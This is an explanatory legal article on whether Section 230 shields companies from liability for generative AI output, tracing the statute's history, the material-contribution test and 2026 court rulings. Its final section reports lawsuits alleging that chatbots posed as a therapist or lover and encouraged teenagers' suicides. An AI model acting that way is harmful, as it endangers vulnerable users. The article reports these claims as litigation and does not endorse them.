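# Whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields generative AI outputs from liability

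## What Section 230 says and why AI output is a new question

Section 230, a US federal law in force since 1996, stops courts from holding a website, app or other online service liable for what other people post on it. A person defamed in a Facebook comment can sue the commenter but usually not Facebook. Generative AI fits this rule awkwardly because a model, not a person, composes the text or images (the output) in reply to a user's request (the prompt). When a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT produces a false and damaging sentence, the company that runs it may want the same protection as Facebook. Whether Section 230 applies depends on whether the output counts as information provided by someone else or by the company itself.

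### Two rulings about early online services

Before 1996, ordinary defamation law governed online services, and it treated publishers and distributors differently. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is responsible for a libel it repeats as if it had written it. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. The computer services of the early 1990s were a little like both.

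In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the plaintiffs sued CompuServe, a subscription computer network, over statements in an electronic newsletter available in its "Journalism Forum". An outside contractor managed the forum, and CompuServe had no opportunity to see the newsletter before it went up. Judge Peter Leisure, of the federal district court in New York, thought the service was "in essence, an electronic for-profit library". He thought it would burden the free flow of information to hold CompuServe to a stricter standard than a newsstand, and he ruled for the company without a trial.

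Four years later a New York state trial judge, Stuart Ain, reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. In October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a securities firm, of criminal fraud in a share offering, and had called it a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". Prodigy pointed out that users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. But the opinion, reprinted in Computer underground Digest (1995), emphasizes that the company had likened itself in print to a responsible newspaper, issued content guidelines, used software to screen every post for offensive language, and given its "Board Leaders" a function for deleting messages. Ain took this to be editorial control and therefore classed Prodigy as a publisher.

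The contrast between the two companies was less stark than later accounts suggest. CompuServe's contractor had agreed to review, edit and delete material in the forum, although Quartz (2026), retelling the cases in an article about chatbots, says CompuServe made no attempt at moderation. Quartz also says Stratton Oakmont won its suit, when the firm had won only a ruling on two preliminary points. That October, the firm agreed to drop its $200 million claim and promised not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to have the ruling overturned, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995).

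Together, the two decisions gave services an incentive not to moderate, because a service that took down some offensive posts risked more liability for the ones it missed than a service that took down none. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden introduced Section 230 to remove that incentive, and President Clinton signed it into law on 8 February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. *Section 230: A Juridical History* (2025) describes its later success as "something of an accident", since the provision was an afterthought to an act that was mostly about indecent material. The Supreme Court struck down central parts of the act in 1997, but Section 230 remained in force.

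The most important fact in this history for the AI question is that nobody in either case suggested that CompuServe or Prodigy had written the offending words. The dispute was about a company's liability for carrying other people's words, and that was the problem Congress was considering when it wrote Section 230.

### The operative words

The protection sits in subsection (c)(1), a single sentence of twenty-six words. Its grammar yields the three things that a defendant has to show.

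Section 230 protects a "provider or user of an interactive computer service", so the defendant must run or use such a service. The definition covers any information service, system or access software provider (a category for certain software tools, which AI companies may try to invoke) that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". Courts read this definition broadly. *Section 230: An Overview* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, lists decisions that applied it to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, and also to broadband companies, web hosts, libraries and employers who give staff computer access. A chatbot that millions of people reach through a company's servers should easily meet the definition, but a model that someone downloads and runs on a laptop fits less clearly.

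The sentence goes on to say that no such provider or user "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of certain information. The defendant must therefore show that the plaintiff's claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker. Defamation is the standard case, because publication is part of the wrong. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the most influential early decision, a federal appeals court held that the statute bars suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. The court held that the statute also bars liability under the older rule for distributors, so a service does not lose its protection merely because someone has told it about a libel. The statute does not bar claims about something other than publishing, so plaintiffs who sue AI companies have a reason to frame their complaints as claims of that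 kind.

The AI question mostly depends on the next requirement, that the information be "provided by another information content provider". The U.S. Code defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people online. Partial responsibility is enough, and a company can be both a service and a content provider. A newspaper's website, for example, is a service when it hosts readers' comments and a content provider when it runs its own articles. According to Brannon and Holmes, the decisive question is whether the service developed the particular content on which the plaintiff bases the claim. Many courts answer it by asking whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

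A companion provision, (c)(2), protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It directly addresses the Prodigy problem but is less relevant to AI output, since people who sue over a chatbot's answer are complaining about its content, not about a deleted post.

Courts have applied (c)(1) so broadly that some judges have objected. Brannon and Holmes quote two of them. Judge Robert Katzmann wrote in a 2019 case against Facebook that the immunity now covers activities "undreamt of in 1996", and in 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas contrasted the modest text with the broad reading courts had given it. An AI company that relies on Section 230 is asking courts to extend the immunity further when there is some support for narrowing it.

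### What the statute leaves alone

Subsection (e) lists bodies of law that Section 230 does not displace. These laws apply to an AI company no matter who a court decides provided the output.

- Federal criminal law. The subsection expressly mentions the statutes on obscenity and on the sexual exploitation of children, so a federal prosecutor who brings charges over an illegal image need not worry about Section 230.
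- Intellectual property law. A copyright owner who sues over a model's output does not have to get past the statute either, though the owner still has to prove infringement.
- The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, and similar state laws.
- Certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, which Congress added in 2018.

States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but nobody may bring a claim under a state or local law that is inconsistent with it. This makes the defence especially important in private lawsuits, because defamation and negligence are mostly matters of state law. Section 230 could also limit a state's power to make AI companies liable for their models' output, if that output counts as someone else's information.

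If Section 230 does not apply, the plaintiff still has to prove every part of the underlying claim, and the company can still raise other defences, including free speech.

### One false sentence, from a user and from a chatbot

Suppose that a user of a local discussion forum falsely writes that the owner of the town bakery went to prison for fraud, and she sues the company that runs the forum for defamation. The company operates a server that many users can reach, her claim faults it for publishing the sentence, and someone else wrote the sentence. These facts meet the conditions of Section 230, so the court should dismiss the claim. The baker can still sue the user if she can identify them.

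Now suppose someone asks a chatbot about the owner of the bakery and it returns the same sentence, word for word. The chatbot's company also runs a service that many people reach through its servers, and the claim is still for defamation. But there is no forum user, and the person who asked the question made no accusation. If no one else supplied the accusation either, it is hard to say who the "other" content provider is, and the company starts to look like the provider itself.

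Whether that reasoning holds depends on how a model produces text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of existing writing, much of it from the internet, and it learns statistical patterns in which words tend to follow which. It responds to a prompt by repeatedly picking a plausible next word. The reply may reproduce a passage from the training data, combine scattered pieces of it, or contain a claim that appears nowhere in it (a "hallucination"). The same prompt can also produce different replies.

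Every output draws on other people's writing, but it does not have to repeat anything they wrote. Someone on the internet may have written that the baker went to prison, or the model may have attached a stranger's conviction to her name. In the second case, every source was accurate and only the combination is false. The facts would be closer to the forum case if the user had pasted in the accusation and asked the chatbot to correct the spelling, since it would then be natural to say that the user provided it.

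The forum case also differs in practice, because the statute leaves the baker with someone to sue. If it protects the chatbot's company too, she may have nobody, because the person who asked the question did nothing wrong. This makes the broad reading harder to accept than it was for bulletin boards, though it does not settle what (c)(1) means.

### How the question came to be recorded as open

By the end of 2023, people had begun to sue over AI-generated statements. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress dated 28 December 2023, described two suits. A radio host alleged that ChatGPT had defamed him. Another man alleged that Microsoft's Bing search engine had produced an AI summary that mixed facts about him with facts about a man of similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Neither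 defendant had yet raised Section 230. The briefing stated that courts "have not yet decided whether or how" the statute could serve as a defence against claims over generative AI output. It added that these suits might not resolve the question, since they could be settled or decided on other grounds. The Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230.

The briefing said courts would likely look closely at how the particular product generates its output and which aspect of that output the plaintiff says is illegal. It did not predict which side would win, and said the outcome could differ between products or between claims about the same product. That seems right, so there is no single answer to whether Section 230 covers AI.

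RAND, a policy research institute, published two reports in 2024 on AI and US tort law (the law under which people sue for injuries). The table of contents for *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) lists a section on "The Application of Section 230 to AI". The report's main findings concern tort law as a whole. It finds that developers face considerable liability exposure for harms their models cause, that the ordinary duty to take reasonable care applies to them even if no legislature passes an AI law, and that there is "substantial uncertainty" about how courts will apply existing doctrine. Immunity under Section 230 matters because of this exposure. The other report, *Liability for harms from AI systems* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), also covers how tort law applies to AI harms. *Navigating AI liability* (2024),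 a local news summary of a report it does not name, states that the applicability of Section 230 "remains uncertain for AI-related harms".

*Unsettled Law* (2024), a survey of the legal problems that generative AI raises, suggested that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview may themselves be the speakers, because the technology lets companies create entirely new sentences, and that they could therefore lose Section 230's protection. In October 2025, Fortune reported that no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. The legal experts it consulted doubted that the statute would fully protect AI that causes serious harm, especially to minors. Courts have since begun to address parts of the question.

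In January 2026, Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) still described Section 230's fit with AI output as unclear. It cited law professor Eric Goldman, who has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the prompting user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Sharing responsibility with the user might not protect the company, because under (f)(3) being responsible even "in part" makes a company an information content provider. A company that helped create the unlawful part of an answer would have trouble calling that part another's information.

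## Who creates a model's answer under the statute

The argument against protection has three premises: Section 230(c)(1) covers only information provided by someone else, a company responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it, and a generative model composes wording that no user supplied. If all three hold, the company behind the model is a provider of the answer, so (c)(1) does not cover it.

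The first two premises come almost word for word from the statute, so most of the dispute is about the third and about what "development" means. Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model does not develop content, at least in part, when it drafts text at a user's request. By contrast, he pointed out, Twitter does not draft its users' tweets, and most Google results only identify existing websites. Perault was not simply reading his own preference into the text, since he thought losing immunity would be costly and might keep useful products off the market.

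### The roommate website and the meaning of "development"

A literal reading of "in part" would cover nearly every website, since almost all of them format, sort or frame what their users post. The leading case on this problem is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), decided by eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

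Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who needed one. Before subscribers could search or post, they had to use drop-down menus to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to state their preferences about the same things in a roommate. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging illegal discrimination, and the company replied that the subscribers had provided the information. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski agreed that they had, but concluded that the site was also an information content provider because it had helped to develop the profiles by asking the questions, limiting the possible answers and refusing service to anyone who would not reply.

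The site also had an open "Additional Comments" box. It kept its immunity for what subscribers typed there, even if it was discriminatory, because the prompt was generic and the company did not tell anyone what to write.

Kozinski defined "development" of content as "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", not merely adding to the content generally. His example was an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art. That deletion creates the libel, whereas correcting the message's spelling would have been harmless. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the same court later distinguished taking the steps needed to display unlawful content from being responsible for what makes it unlawful.

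The court also contrasted Roommates.com with ordinary search engines, which do not use unlawful criteria to limit a search. Courts have developed this contrast into the idea of a neutral tool, a feature that serves both lawful and unlawful uses and leaves the unlawful part to the user.

Under this test, a court in a defamation case has to find out who added the false and damaging claim, because that claim is what makes the sentence unlawful. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that a company whose program makes accusations out of text that contains none is "surely" a material contributor. The court in *Roommates.com* wrote that sites are immune if they neither encourage illegal content nor require users to enter it, which seems to help AI companies. Volokh argues that the court was referring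 to websites that republish what users type in, not to a website that writes something itself.

### Gorsuch, Cox and Wyden

In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a suit over YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos. According to the official transcript, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today". He said this would be content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, "and that is not protected".

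Gorsuch followed the remark with "let's assume that's right" and went on to a question about YouTube, though commentators often quote it as his view of chatbots. He was questioning the neutral tools test. He suggested that an algorithm could follow neutral rules and still generate content, and that the Ninth Circuit might have missed this possibility. The remark is some evidence of how one justice reads Section 230, but the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute.

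Wyden and Cox, who wrote the statute, said in *The authors of Section 230* (2023) that a company gets no immunity for material it helped to make, and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Cox had already applied this to a real example in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023). ChatGPT had falsely reported that a named law professor sexually harassed a student, and had cited a newspaper article that did not exist. In his view, Section 230 "clearly would not protect that".

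Wyden repeated the point to Gizmodo when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were making sexualised images of real people. But he also told KLCC (2026), an Oregon public radio station, that he would like the law's coverage of AI tools clarified, which is in some tension with the claim that the law is already clear.

Courts interpret the words that Congress enacted, so what two of its members, Cox and Wyden, said decades later has little formal weight. Their statements are still informative because both men usually defend the statute, and Cox was a director of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, when he made his.

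### The case for protection and the replies to it

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, set out the fullest case for immunity in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (Techdirt, 2023). She disagreed with Perault and the legislators who wrote the statute, and thought generative AI was much less exceptional than people assumed.

Miers argues that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types a request, and that the user chooses the subject and the task. The service does not encourage unlawful requests, and OpenAI tries to make the model refuse them. On this view, the prompt window is like the "Additional Comments" box. Replying to a reader below the article, Miers called this her strongest argument, though she was unsure what would follow once a system acted without human prompting.

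The argument that the user provides the content works well when the prompt contains the harmful material, but much less well when the prompt is an innocent question. Someone who asks a journalist what she knows about a local shopkeeper causes her to answer, but does not provide the answer. Showing that the user is a provider also doesn't settle whether the chatbot company is one, because in *Roommates.com* both the subscribers and the website were providers. The website's comments box displayed what the subscriber had typed, whereas a chatbot displays something the user has not seen before.

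Another argument concerns the training data. Miers described ChatGPT's output as entirely third-party information from the web, which an algorithm rearranges. Veronica Arias takes a similar position in an article summarised in *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, a January 2026 survey of scholarship in The Regulatory Review. She argues that the platform cannot be the speaker because all the content comes from third parties.

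Volokh replies that people also learn their words from others. A blogger may have immunity for reposting a passage found online, but not for a new libel that he assembles by taking each word from a different page. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, says more bluntly that "I learned it on YouTube" is no excuse. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, adds that the "remix" defence should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot published it. Miers herself conceded that the remixing argument was not her best. It is too broad, since it would attribute almost every English sentence to someone other than its writer.

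A more technical argument relies on the statute's definition of an access software provider. The definition, reproduced in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (Ryan, 2024), covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "organize, reorganize, or translate" it. Congress evidently expected protected services to process material, and language models digest and reorganise a great deal of it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised the structural version of this point in *Gonzalez*, suggesting that if websites lost their immunity for organising content, the activity that qualified them for protection would also disqualify them.

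But (c)(1) requires both that the company run an interactive computer service and that the information come from someone else, and the definition settles only the first. Ryan expects many generative systems to count as interactive computer services but predicts that courts will refuse immunity where the system materially contributes to the content.

Kavanaugh's point limits this reply, because treating all digesting as development would leave little for the category to protect. The better conclusion is that the list supports immunity for summaries but not for invented content, since each listed verb describes an action on existing content and the list does not include "write" or "compose".

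Precedent on search engines gives the companies stronger support. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reviews decisions on snippets, the short extracts shown beneath a search result's link. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google over a snippet in which the plaintiff's name followed the words "indecency with a child". The source page had listed his unrelated lawsuit directly after a child-indecency case, and Google's extract ran the two together. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a trial court protected search results that an algorithm had selected by "neutral and objective criteria". It also protected autocomplete suggestions, because they showed only that other websites and users had connected the plaintiff's name with certain terms.

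*O'Kroley* is especially useful to an AI company because Google's automatic editing created the misleading impression, although every word in the snippet was on the source page. Even the lawyer suing Google in *Gonzalez* conceded that a search engine is not liable for a defamatory snippet "because they didn't write that", but this concession does not help a company whose model wrote the text.

A neutral algorithm may show that a company did not set out to defame anybody, but it does not mean that someone else supplied the libel. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke says that some courts have excused companies whose algorithms are "content neutral", and that an AI company could claim the same for its model. Walke thinks the statute's text weighs against that claim because the platform's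 own code generates the content.

### Recommendations as a platform's own speech

In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, further narrowed platforms' protection. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on her "For You Page". Other users made the videos, but the court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity and therefore "first-party speech", which Section 230 does not protect. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court had said that the First Amendment protects platforms when they compile other people's posts.

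If choosing and arranging other people's videos is the platform's own speech, composing a new paragraph should be even more clearly so. But the judges said they reached their conclusion "specifically because" the recommendation did not depend on any specific user input, and they suggested that a video found through TikTok's search function might be different. Chatbots answer specific requests, so their owners can argue that the answers are like search results, although the judges were thinking of a search through a "repository of third-party content".

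The decision is also contested, and the judges acknowledged that it might depart from the earlier views of other appeals courts. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) objects that an "expressive product" under the First Amendment need not be the platform's own speech under Section 230, and that the statute's definitions include curating. That objection seems strong for recommendations, but it matters much less for generated text, where the case against immunity does not depend on *Anderson*.

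### The baker's case in five versions

The false sentence about the baker going to prison for fraud is equally damaging however it reaches a reader, but the strength of the company's defence depends on how it gets there.

If the chatbot **quotes the sentence verbatim** from a local blog and links to it, the company should have immunity. Volokh would agree, since he distinguishes AI libels from quotations. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor whom Nolan interviewed, says that immunity often still applies when AI pulls quotes or snippets as a search engine does. But the choice of what to quote can put immunity in doubt. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and quoted a medical website's list of what not to do. They doubt that Section 230 would protect such an answer, even though the website supplied every word.

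Suppose a chatbot accurately summarises, in one sentence, a long blog post about a baker's supposed crime and imprisonment. The model chose the wording, but the accusation came from the blog. Perault would probably call this development, because he applies that term to text a model writes to summarise search results. Volokh accepts that an accurate restatement may still be immune. *Roommates.com* supports Volokh's position, since the summary added nothing that made the claim unlawful.

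A chatbot can also distort a source when summarizing it. Suppose the blog said that the baker testified against a supplier who went to prison for fraud, and the chatbot says that the baker went to prison. The baker should win this point, because the change is close to Kozinski's example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a user's message. The company would cite *O'Kroley*, but Google cut and joined existing words in that case, while the model wrote a claim the blog never made. A closer precedent is *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), in which a federal appeals court refused immunity where the defendant's own processing of public records had allegedly produced the inaccuracies. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, considers *Henderson* an instructive analogy for chatbots, and Miers warned in 2023 that the case could be a problem for AI defendants.

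If a user types a libellous accusation against a baker and asks a chatbot to turn it into a press release, the chatbot's company has a good defence because the user supplied the defamatory content. The defence is weaker if the model adds that the baker served three years in a named prison, since the user never said that. If the user asks only for "a scandal about the baker" and the model chooses fraud, the user wanted a libel but the model supplied its content. That counts against the company because the statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information.

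Suppose someone asks a chatbot who owns a bakery, and it invents a claim that the owner went to prison, though no source connects her with any crime. The company can argue only that the answer came from the user's prompt, but the prompt contained no accusation. The James Madison Institute (2025), which is wary of liability rules that restrain speech, accepts that models can materially contribute to "original, unattributable, unlawful speech", though it thinks such cases are narrow.

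Miers's position is therefore most persuasive when a model repeats what a user dictated or quotes a source, and Volokh's when the model invents or distorts a claim. These cases may be hard to tell apart in practice. If a chatbot searches the web and cites pages, its answer can be compared with those pages. But a model that answers from training alone may leave no identifiable source, and the parties could argue over whether anyone had ever published the accusation.

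### How improving a model may weaken the defence

Henderson and colleagues also found that a company's engineering choices can change its legal position, sometimes in perverse ways. A model that only predicts text from its training data is unlikely to get immunity in many cases because it generates new content, while a system that can only quote has a much better chance. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and writes an answer from them, falls in between because the answer may still contain claims that none of the documents make.

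Human feedback complicates the question of who creates a model's answer. Companies hire people to write good sample answers and rate the model's attempts, then train the model on the results. This makes answers safer, but it makes the company look more like an author producing speech for its own platform. Ratings from ordinary users, given without the company's direction, may count as third-party material, but users can push a model toward abusive output. So a company that passes on horrific third-party text verbatim might keep its immunity, while one that trains its model to write something better might lose it. The article compares this with Prodigy's position before 1996.

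As a partial remedy, Henderson and colleagues propose a broad reading of (c)(2), the provision on removing objectionable material in good faith. They argue that a company that would not otherwise be liable should not become liable because it tried to remove false speech. They admit that courts might not extend the provision to messages the company crafted itself.

The incentive is real, but it probably applies mainly to systems that stay close to their sources, which could lose some protection by moving from quoting to careful paraphrase. A company that already lacks immunity for what its model composes has no Section 230 protection to lose by training it better. And under the material contribution test, paying contractors to write polite and accurate sample answers does not obviously contribute to a model's later false accusation against a baker. It would be different if the samples had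 taught the model to make that kind of accusation.

### What later scholarship adds

Writing from 2025 and 2026 tends to analyze each function of an AI product separately. Villanueva considers X users who ask Grok whether a war video is genuine. X has its strongest claim to immunity for the video itself, because a user posted it. If Grok only points to existing reporting, X can still argue that Grok is a neutral tool. But if Grok declares the video authentic, that verdict is a separate piece of information that X has trouble attributing to anyone else.

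Others doubt that technical detail can settle the matter. In an essay that The Regulatory Review summarises, Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones show that lawyers can attribute an output to the tool, the user or the developer, and that each choice serves different values. They want those values decided first. Louis Shaheen, whose article appears in the same survey, is one of the few to conclude that the existing text shields AI companies. Shaheen reasons that the output stems from users' prompts and that courts have tended to resolve doubts in favour of immunity, but considers the result overbroad and harmful, and would make protection depend on steps to prevent harm.

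Miers has become less confident that Section 230 will shield generative AI from liability. In January 2026 she told Reason that generative AI would eventually need a new kind of immunity suited to its "mixed authorship dynamics". A month later, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she had told a symposium she could no longer say "with a straight face" that the statute guarantees protection even to services that host or engage with third-party content.

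## What courts have ruled and what AI companies have argued

The most direct rulings on AI-generated content so far concern advertisements, not chatbots. On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, decided two cases about scam investment ads on Facebook and Instagram. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers used the ads to lure people into WhatsApp groups, promoted a Chinese penny stock there, and sold their own shares after the price rose. Meta, which owns all three services, invoked Section 230 in both cases. Seeborg rejected the defence in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written parts of the ads, but mostly accepted it in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta had spread the ads.

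### Writing an ad and spreading an ad

The plaintiffs in *Bouck* were investors who fell for the scheme. One ad seemed to show Kevin O'Leary, a businessman from the TV programme *Shark Tank*, recommending a private stock-tip group. Another used Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist, to promote free training with supposed daily returns of 30–40%.

Law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes the three Meta tools in dispute. Flexible Format picks the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will perform best. Dynamic Creative combines an advertiser's images, videos and text into different versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write variations of the text, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to join a WhatsApp group.

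Meta argued that these were neutral tools and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg disagreed, partly because of a test by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool's ads repeated the phrase but also added new lines, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

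In the test, the journalist supplied the promise of 10% a week and Meta's model added the "proven system," much as a chatbot might add a false detail when a user asks it to turn an accusation into a press release. But the test does not show who wrote the ads that deceived the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Meta's tools at least to make versions of the Subramanian ad, and they would eventually have had to prove which false statements the AI added.

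Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a decision by P. Casey Pitts, a judge on the same court. Scammers had impersonated a prominent businessman in cryptocurrency ads, and he alleged that Meta's tools affected how the ads looked. Pitts found a factual dispute over whether the tools could have contributed to the ads' illegality, so he let the case proceed. Seeborg read *Forrest* as accepting that optimising an ad's appearance to attract more engagement was enough to lose immunity. The law firm Finnegan reports that Seeborg thought the facts in *Bouck* were stronger.

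That reading of *Forrest* is the weaker part of the ruling. The material contribution test is whether the service helped make the content unlawful. Making a fraudulent ad more attractive helps the fraud succeed, but a better layout does not make a true statement false. The AI-written text is a firmer basis for the decision because some of it was itself allegedly false.

People whom the scammers had impersonated brought *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) in the Northern District of California. Ads showed a photograph of John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, alongside invented quotations. Someone posing as him then told a WhatsApp group to buy shares in a Chinese healthcare company, which lost about 90% of its value within minutes on 29 July 2025.

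Suddeth and his fellow plaintiffs said the scammers had uploaded the ads themselves. They argued that Meta reviewed the ads and used machine learning to show them to the people most likely to respond, and that it had helped to "develop" the false message by amplifying it. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He compared it with two Ninth Circuit cases in which plaintiffs had sued a discussion website and the dating app Grindr for connecting users who went on to break the law. He said the features were "content neutral" and the scammers had chosen to misuse them.

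Meta used AI in both cases, and kept its Section 230 protection where the AI only distributed what others had written. That distinction is fairly clear in California, but a court bound by *Anderson v. TikTok* might treat the amplification in *Suddeth* as Meta's own speech.

The *Suddeth* plaintiffs also argued that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covered their right to control the commercial use of their names and faces. Seeborg rejected this argument because the Ninth Circuit limits the exception to established federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. Rights in a person's likeness usually come from state law, so people who appear in AI-generated images cannot rely on the exception in the Ninth Circuit and will probably have to show that the AI company helped to create the image.

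### How much *Bouck* settles

*Bouck* was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Section 230 is also an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to prove that it applies. As he explained in *Suddeth*, plaintiffs can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that show a potential dispute about the defence. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, he wrote in *Bouck* that Meta would lose its immunity if the evidence supported the allegations, but he did not find that Meta had lost it.

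The ruling also does not bind other judges. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who analysed the decision for the firm Katten, note that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it. They also defend Meta's position that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, and its output depends on what the advertiser types. That is a fair description of the software, but with a neutral tool the unlawful part is supposed to come from the user, and Advantage+ Creative allegedly generated some of it.

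Their narrower criticism is more persuasive. Seeborg could have denied immunity by finding that Meta had allegedly contributed to the ads, without calling the text Meta's creation. Calling Meta the creator matters even after immunity is denied, because someone who helps another person commit fraud is normally liable only if they knew about it, while a creator can face some claims, such as false advertising, without proof of knowledge or intent.

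Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* suggests that the case could be read broadly to mean that Section 230 covers material a model repeats verbatim but not anything new it adds. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from defence lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, cites *Forrest* and *Bouck* as signs that courts are becoming more reluctant to dismiss such cases early.

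On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* before the plaintiffs could test their allegations. He relied on the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which blocks many state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta had helped to create the ads. Meta replied that, if so, they were suing over Meta's own false statements, which had led them to buy shares, and the 1998 act barred their claims. Seeborg agreed that the plaintiffs were "trying to have it both ways". In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits against Meta for the same reason.

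This left the March ruling on Section 230 in place, but it meant that nobody examined how much of the ads Meta's AI had written. The problem is also specific to securities claims. A person defamed by a chatbot can argue, without triggering the 1998 act, that the company created the statement.

### Suing over a chatbot's design

People who sue over injuries from chatbots often try to avoid treating the company as a publisher or speaker by arguing that it sold a defective product. A similar approach worked in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving and allegedly encouraged teenagers to speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap could have designed a safer filter without moderating users' posts.

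The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) restates the test that Section 230 bars a claim if the duty the company allegedly broke would require it to monitor third-party content. A plaintiff therefore cannot avoid Section 230 just by calling something a design flaw. The trial judge in that litigation, which concerns the alleged addictiveness of Facebook and Instagram, let many claims go forward but held that Section 230 barred others because the features they challenged were ways of publishing users' posts.

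Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot. The lack of an age check is a flaw whatever the chatbot writes. But if plaintiffs claim that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, a safer design would largely mean different words, so the company can reply that they are really suing it as a speaker. Section 230 also requires the company to show that someone else provided the words, which becomes harder the more the case depends on what the chatbot wrote.

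Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that Character.AI programmed its chatbots to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. Brittain reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* that the companies had argued free speech, though some accounts describe the ruling as a rejection of a Section 230 defense. Conway was not persuaded, at that stage, that "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech.

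Character.AI had not claimed Section 230 protection, according to Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on the case against the company. He told Nolan that this was a kind of recognition that the defence was probably not valid for chatbots. He may be right, but the company could also have had tactical reasons for leading with a free speech defence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

OpenAI pleaded Section 230 as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit in a California state court by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The defence appeared in the company's November 2025 answer, but Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* describes a filing mostly about other things. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Defendants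 commonly list any defence they might want later, so the plea is weak evidence that OpenAI expects to win on Section 230. No court appears to have ruled on the defence yet.

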